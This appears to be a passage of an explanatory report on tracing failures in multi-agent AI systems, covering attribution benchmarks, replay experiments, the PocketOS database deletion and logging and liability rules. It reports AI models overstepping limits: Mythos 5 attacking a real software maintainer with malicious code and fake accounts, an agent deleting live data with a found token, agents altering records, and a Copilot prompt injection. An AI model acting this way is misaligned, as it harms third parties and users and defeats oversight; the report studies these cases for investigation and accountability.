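Some of the methods did worse than chance. For traces from the automatically assembled teams, which average only about nine steps, Liao and colleagues list a score of 19.1% for picking a step at random and 15.9% for the all-at-once method.

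### Following an error through the trace

A trace shows the order of events, but an agent may use information from many steps earlier and ignore the message just before its own. Newer methods therefore begin by drawing a *dependency graph*, in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from one step to a later step that depended on it. In the invitation example, arrows would run from Researcher to Writer, Writer to Checker, and Checker to Sender.

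*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark suspicious steps and draw a graph of causal arrows around them. An arrow can link two steps only if the first came earlier, the second would not have happened without it, and the first was enough to make the second plausible. The model uses the graph to choose a likely decisive error, then searches forwards and backwards from it for a better candidate.

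To compare candidates, the model writes a corrected version of each step. It estimates the outcome with only the first step corrected, then with the first two corrected, and so on. A step's score is the improvement when its correction is added. Suppose the match between the estimated and desired outcomes is 0.2 before any corrections, still 0.2 after correcting Planner, and 0.9 after also correcting Researcher. Researcher's score is 0.7. Checker's will be close to 0, because there is no longer a wrong number to catch. If the model had added corrections from the last step backward, Checker would have received most of the credit. The Shapley value avoids this dependence on order.

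Liao and colleagues work backwards from the visible failure to find every step that supplied information to it. They then go forwards through those steps and use a model to note where an error enters, which agents pass it on, and whether any agent changes or corrects it. For example, Researcher introduces the wrong number, Writer passes it on, and Sender makes it visible. They search separately for loops, in which agents keep attempting the same thing without progress. Each search suggests at most two steps, and a model judges which step, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

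Both searches contribute to the result. When Liao and colleagues removed the propagation search, step accuracy on Magentic-One's traces fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Without the loop search, accuracy on the other traces fell from 50% to 33.3%.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

The table shows the step accuracy that Liao and colleagues report on Who&When. None of these methods was given the correct answer to the original question.

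| Method | Automatically assembled teams (126 traces) | Magentic-One (58 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| CHIEF, the previous best | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Liao and colleagues' method found the right agent in 66.7% of cases for the assembled teams and 74.1% for Magentic-One. That is a large improvement on the first methods, but on Magentic-One the method was right on only two more of the 58 traces than CHIEF.

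Wang and colleagues tested their method on the same traces with six language models, but gave it the correct answers. Averaged over the models, it found the step that caused the failure in 44.8% of cases for the assembled teams and 20.7% for Magentic-One. All-at-once prompting averaged 20.8% and 3.7% under the same conditions.

Chen and colleagues built a separate benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems. It records what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Given these records and the correct answers to the tasks, their best method that only read the traces found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, it found the step in 17%. These figures can't be ranked against the Who&When scores because the traces differ. The benchmarks also define a correct attribution differently, so a program that blamed Researcher would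 be right under only one of the definitions.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Chen and colleagues report a step accuracy of 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the trace and 52% when it was in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later. This is discouraging for efforts to trace a harm back through a long chain to the act that triggered it.

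Most of these tests used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so they may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. However, a newer model doesn't always do better. Liao and colleagues tried their method with GPT-4o and three more recent models, and GPT-4o did best.

### Running the failure again

Liao's and Wang's methods use a model to predict what a correction would have done. In *replay*, an engineer tests the correction by restoring the run to the moment before a suspected step, changing that step and letting the agents continue. The engineer also needs reruns without the change, for comparison.

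One rerun of each kind isn't enough, because agents built on language models can behave differently each time. In a security test described below, a model broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An engineer who changed something irrelevant and reran that test once would have about a 79% chance of seeing no violation. The engineer would need 13 clean reruns in a row to bring the chance of such a streak happening by luck below 5%.

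Suppose that 60 of 100 unchanged reruns fail, but only 20 of 100 fail when the engineer corrects Checker's step. The correction would then have prevented at least two-thirds of the failures, by the same reasoning as for Vaid's cheating agents. The engineer still wouldn't know whether it would have prevented the original failure.

Replay raised the step accuracy of Chen and colleagues' program only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the right step in about seven more of the 220 traces. The program replays only the candidate steps it has picked from the trace, so it can reject wrong candidates but may never test the step that caused the failure.

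### Testing one suspected cause

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing several models on a cybersecurity exercise with access to the live internet. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character, which suggested that it may have attacked because it didn't know the maintainer was real.

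Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers restored the run to just before the model submitted the code and added to its summary up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

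After about four additions, the model usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So better information about the maintainer probably would not have stopped the attack at that point. The explicit ban stopped it in most runs, but the researchers tested the ban together with the 16 additions, so we don't know how well it would have worked alone.

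The plan to attack may even have caused the false belief. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but describe their evidence for this as indirect.

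They also put other models in Mythos 5's place. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both frequently continued the attack, even in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. But in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, in which each model had to develop an attack itself, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver one, Opus 5 did in 1% of runs, and Mythos 5 did in 60%.

One explanation is that a model starting just before the attack inherits Mythos 5's plan, just as a careful driver who replaces C at the last moment inherits C's short gap. Another is that Opus 5 suspected more often than Mythos 5 that the scenarios were tests. An investigator could better distinguish these explanations by replaying the original run from several earlier points.

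### What does a correct answer show?

Experts chose the labels in Who&When by judgment, without rerunning the tasks. A program that is scored as correct has agreed with the experts about which correction would have worked. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them.

Annotators seem to disagree more on longer traces. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measures agreement among three annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.91 on traces that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on programming traces that averaged 120.

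*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. When the researchers asked language models for several answers, the models found many of the same explanations as the experts. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are. That is plausible, although a model is also more likely to be marked correct when more answers are accepted.

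Researchers can avoid relying on expert judgment by creating the failures themselves. The benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 such failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. That failure is good evidence that the inserted error mattered, but inserted errors can be unnaturally easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies cues in Who&When Pro that could help a program guess the label. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones.

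Even perfect labels would not settle which error to blame when there are several. If a task fails only because two errors occur together, correcting either one would save it, and choosing the earlier is just a convention. If each error is enough by itself, like the match and the lightning, neither is decisive. In that situation, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would help most. In one of their examples, an agent collected incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, a second passed them on without checking them, and a third made up an answer. They blame the third, since correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully fixed the failure.

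Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A program that must always name an agent would have wrongly attributed those failures to one. Such a program also couldn't have identified OpenAI's decision to resume its tests as a cause, because that decision wasn't a step in any agent's trace.

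The best place for a repair may be in yet another part of the system. The event's organisers could instruct Researcher to look up capacities, or make Checker open the website. But it might be safer to have ordinary software block any mailing to more people than the hall's recorded capacity, which would also catch mistakes by other agents. This would change Sender's tools, although Sender did nothing wrong.

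A program that finds the right step a third or half of the time can still be useful to a developer, because checking a wrong suggestion takes only a few minutes. A wrong answer in a dispute over liability could do someone much more harm. Wang and colleagues warn that their method is a diagnostic aid and not an automated way to hold anyone accountable.

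## What records make attribution possible?

A program can look for the decisive error only if somebody kept the trace. When an agent's action also passes through other companies' systems, each company usually holds records that the others can't see. In a case from April 2026, outsiders had only the companies' own accounts, which left many questions open.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume,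 a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

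The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as developers. Railway was a tool provider. Its software responded automatically to the agent's command, and that response links the agent to the harm.

Crane wrote his account roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway didn't yet know whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered it, and Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer has all its data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written database entry dated 27 April, records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The outage figure looks like a misreading of Crane, who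 said he had waited 30 hours for an answer from Railway.

### Which records test which explanation?

Aviation investigators have a method for tracing a crash from an airline's management practices down to a pilot's mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this method to AI agents. It sorts the causes of a failure into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and matches each kind with the records that could confirm it.

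| Kind of factor | What it covers | Possible example at PocketOS | Records that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions, scaffolding | Cursor's safeguards let the command through | System documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the available information | The token could delete live data | User prompts, tool responses, tool permissions |
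| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions |

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors contribute to them. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible flaws in what an agent does or writes, such as overlooking a file, without assuming that agents think like people.

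Each kind of factor has a different possible fix. Anthropic could train the model to ask before it deletes anything, Cursor could block deletion commands, Railway could delay them, and PocketOS could keep powerful tokens out of its files.

Without the right records, two different errors can look the same. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first error but not the second. The model's reasoning trace could help investigators determine which error occurred.

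Even the developer can find it hard to establish system factors. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. Engineers can use a log of the changes to list combinations to test, but the log can't prove that a combination was the cause.

Ezell and colleagues match records to factors a little too neatly in places. For example, they count the user's prompt as evidence about context but not about cognitive errors, even though an investigator has to read the request to tell whether the agent misunderstood it.

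### What would an investigator ask about PocketOS?

| Question | Record that would answer it | What the two companies' accounts contain |
|---|---|---|
| What had the user asked for, and under what rules? | Prompts, system prompt and project rules | Crane's summary and one quoted rule |
| Why did the agent delete the volume? | Reasoning it wrote before the command | An explanation it wrote afterwards |
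| What had it read about the volume? | Files it opened and responses from tools | Only the agent's admission that it hadn't checked |
| What could the token do, and how clear was that to PocketOS? | Railway's token records, and its token page as it looked at the time | Conflicting descriptions |
| What did the agent send to Railway? | Railway's log of requests | The same command in both |
| Which copies of the data survived? | Railway's storage records | A successful recovery, but not which copy Railway used |
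| Would the agent do it again? | The saved run, with the exact model version and settings | No replay |

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can work out a plausible explanation from the conversation so far. Ezell and colleagues caution that even reasoning written before an action may not reflect what produced the action. Other parts of the explanation are easier to check. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and a log of the pages it opened would confirm or refute that.

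There is also some doubt about which rule the agent broke. The rule it quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the delete command sent to Railway was not a git command. The agent treated the rule as covering any destructive action, which is a sensible reading but not the literal one. Its complete instructions would show whether another rule clearly prohibited the deletion. If one did, attention shifts to the model and to Cursor's safeguards. If none did, whoever wrote the rules left a gap.

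The accounts conflict most directly over the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains. Crane writes that every Railway token could do anything anywhere, and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but that the setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose.

Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes, apart from a system for outside apps, limit where a token works but not which operations it allows. Confining the token to staging would have protected the live database. But if PocketOS needed the token for its live website, even a narrower one might have been able to delete the live volume.

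Railway's software is a more certain but-for cause. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs, which also protects customers from human mistakes.

### How can investigators follow a chain between companies?

PocketOS at least knew whose agent had acted. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan considers a harder case, in which company X's agent hands a job to company Y's agent, which calls an agent from company Z. The harm results from a combination that no human chose. California's AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't specify how to divide fault among the three. To do that, a court would need to know what passed between the agents, and Srinivasan writes that most multi-agent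 systems don't record it.

Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. Legislators would then set a rule for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer shows otherwise.

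Suppose a shop's stock agent tells a supplier's ordering agent how many heaters are left, and the supplier's agent orders far too many. The shop's log shows that its agent sent 400, while the supplier's log shows that its agent received 40. Each log alone makes the other company look responsible, but both could be accurate if software between them dropped a zero. To find that out, an investigator has to match the two copies of the message, which is much easier if both carry the same ID.

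Comparing timestamps from different companies also requires their clocks to agree. Suppose the shop's agent notices a mistake and sends a correction at 10:00:30 by the shop's clock, and the supplier's agent places its order at 10:00:45 by the supplier's. The supplier's agent seems to have ignored the correction, but if the supplier's clock is 20 seconds fast, the order went out at 10:00:25, before the shop's agent sent the correction. The companies could synchronise their clocks, or the ordering agent's software could attach to each order the number of the stock message it used. An investigator could then see which figure the agent had relied on even if the clocks were wrong.

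Agents must not be able to alter the records, as some did in the OpenAI incident. A log can also be lost by accident. Crane believed that one command destroyed both his data and his backups because Railway kept them on the same volume, and a log stored where an agent can delete it could be lost the same way. It's safer if separate software writes the log and immediately copies it to storage that accepts new entries but no changes.

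The company itself might still edit its records after an accident. To let others detect this, it could give its partners a *hash* of each entry, a short code calculated from the entry's contents. If anyone later changed the entry, the code would no longer match. The hash can't show that the original entry was true.

Some of the necessary standards partly exist. Srinivasan reports that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has published a format for recording agents' actions and tool calls.

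An investigator needs to identify the deployer and the particular run as well as the developer, because thousands of companies may run agents on the same model. An identifier helps only if the agent presents it. Railway's software treated the delete command like one from any automated script, since the token showed only that the sender had access to the account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and were unlikely to identify themselves. Services could refuse requests from unidentified software, but they would then have to issue identifiers for many harmless scripts as well.

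### What must companies record and report?

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging, but the duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging among the duties the amendment postponed. The dates below come from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable.

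| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Makers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Automatic logging in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logging in AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

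The second date is uncertain. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73, which requires reports of incidents involving high-risk systems, is in a later chapter, so it formally applies already. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is doubtful whether anyone has to file a report under Article 73 before December 2027.

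Once the duty to report serious incidents takes full effect, providers will normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. They will have 10 days if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. Latham & Watkins explain that the reports go to national market surveillance authorities. Under the Omnibus, reports on many systems whose maker also built the underlying model go to the European Commission's AI Office instead.

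Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would require deployers to tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. The provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Without that rule, a provider could repair the software right away and make it impossible to replay the incident faithfully.

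The AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, but such an order only preserves logs that the company hasn't already deleted.

American rules are patchier. Besides the federal reporting order for automated cars, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the PocketOS deletion would not have qualified. The deletion probably would not have triggered the EU's rules for high-risk systems either, because a coding assistant isn't normally considered high-risk.

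### Is it worth keeping all this?

Full logs contain much that is unrelated to an incident. PocketOS's logs, for example, could include the names and payments of people who rented cars. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose including a redacted log in the incident report, along with the model version and basic facts about the tools. Companies would keep the full log and give it to investigators on request.

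Deleting logs after a fixed time protects privacy, but it can erase the record of how a slow chain of reactions began. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have no data stored. In the Hugging Face incident, 69 days passed between the first note on OpenAI's package server and the day OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the break-in. Under a 30-day limit, the first note would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases, and extending storage whenever an investigation begins. This also limits storage costs, since companies could delete most ordinary logs early.

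Investigators may need to see scaffolding code or examine the model itself, but they don't need to publish these trade secrets. Companies could protect the secrets by offering supervised access on their own premises. They already have some experience working with outsiders. For example, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

Companies' incentive not to record anything is harder to deal with. A log that helps an investigator find a fault can also help a victim prove it in court, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account. Ezell and colleagues write that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. The European Commission lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73, so a company has reason to worry that a candid report could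 be used against it.

Ezell and colleagues call for confidential channels for reporting AI incidents. American transport law goes further by limiting what can be used in court. People suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident as evidence, but they can generally use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI incidents could let engineers speak openly about what they think went wrong, while still letting people who were harmed use the logs as evidence. However, the public can't check an analysis that stays confidential. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

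Another response is to penalize parties that withhold records, as the EU's new product liability rules do for manufacturers that defy a disclosure order. It is less clear what a court should do when no log was ever kept, which is a good reason to require logging for agents that can do serious damage.

Companies also have their own reasons to keep logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that test scores can hide both an agent's abilities and its dangerous actions. Records can also clear a company of blame as well as implicate it. If Railway had saved an image of its token page as Crane saw it, one of the two companies could probably have settled their main factual dispute quickly.
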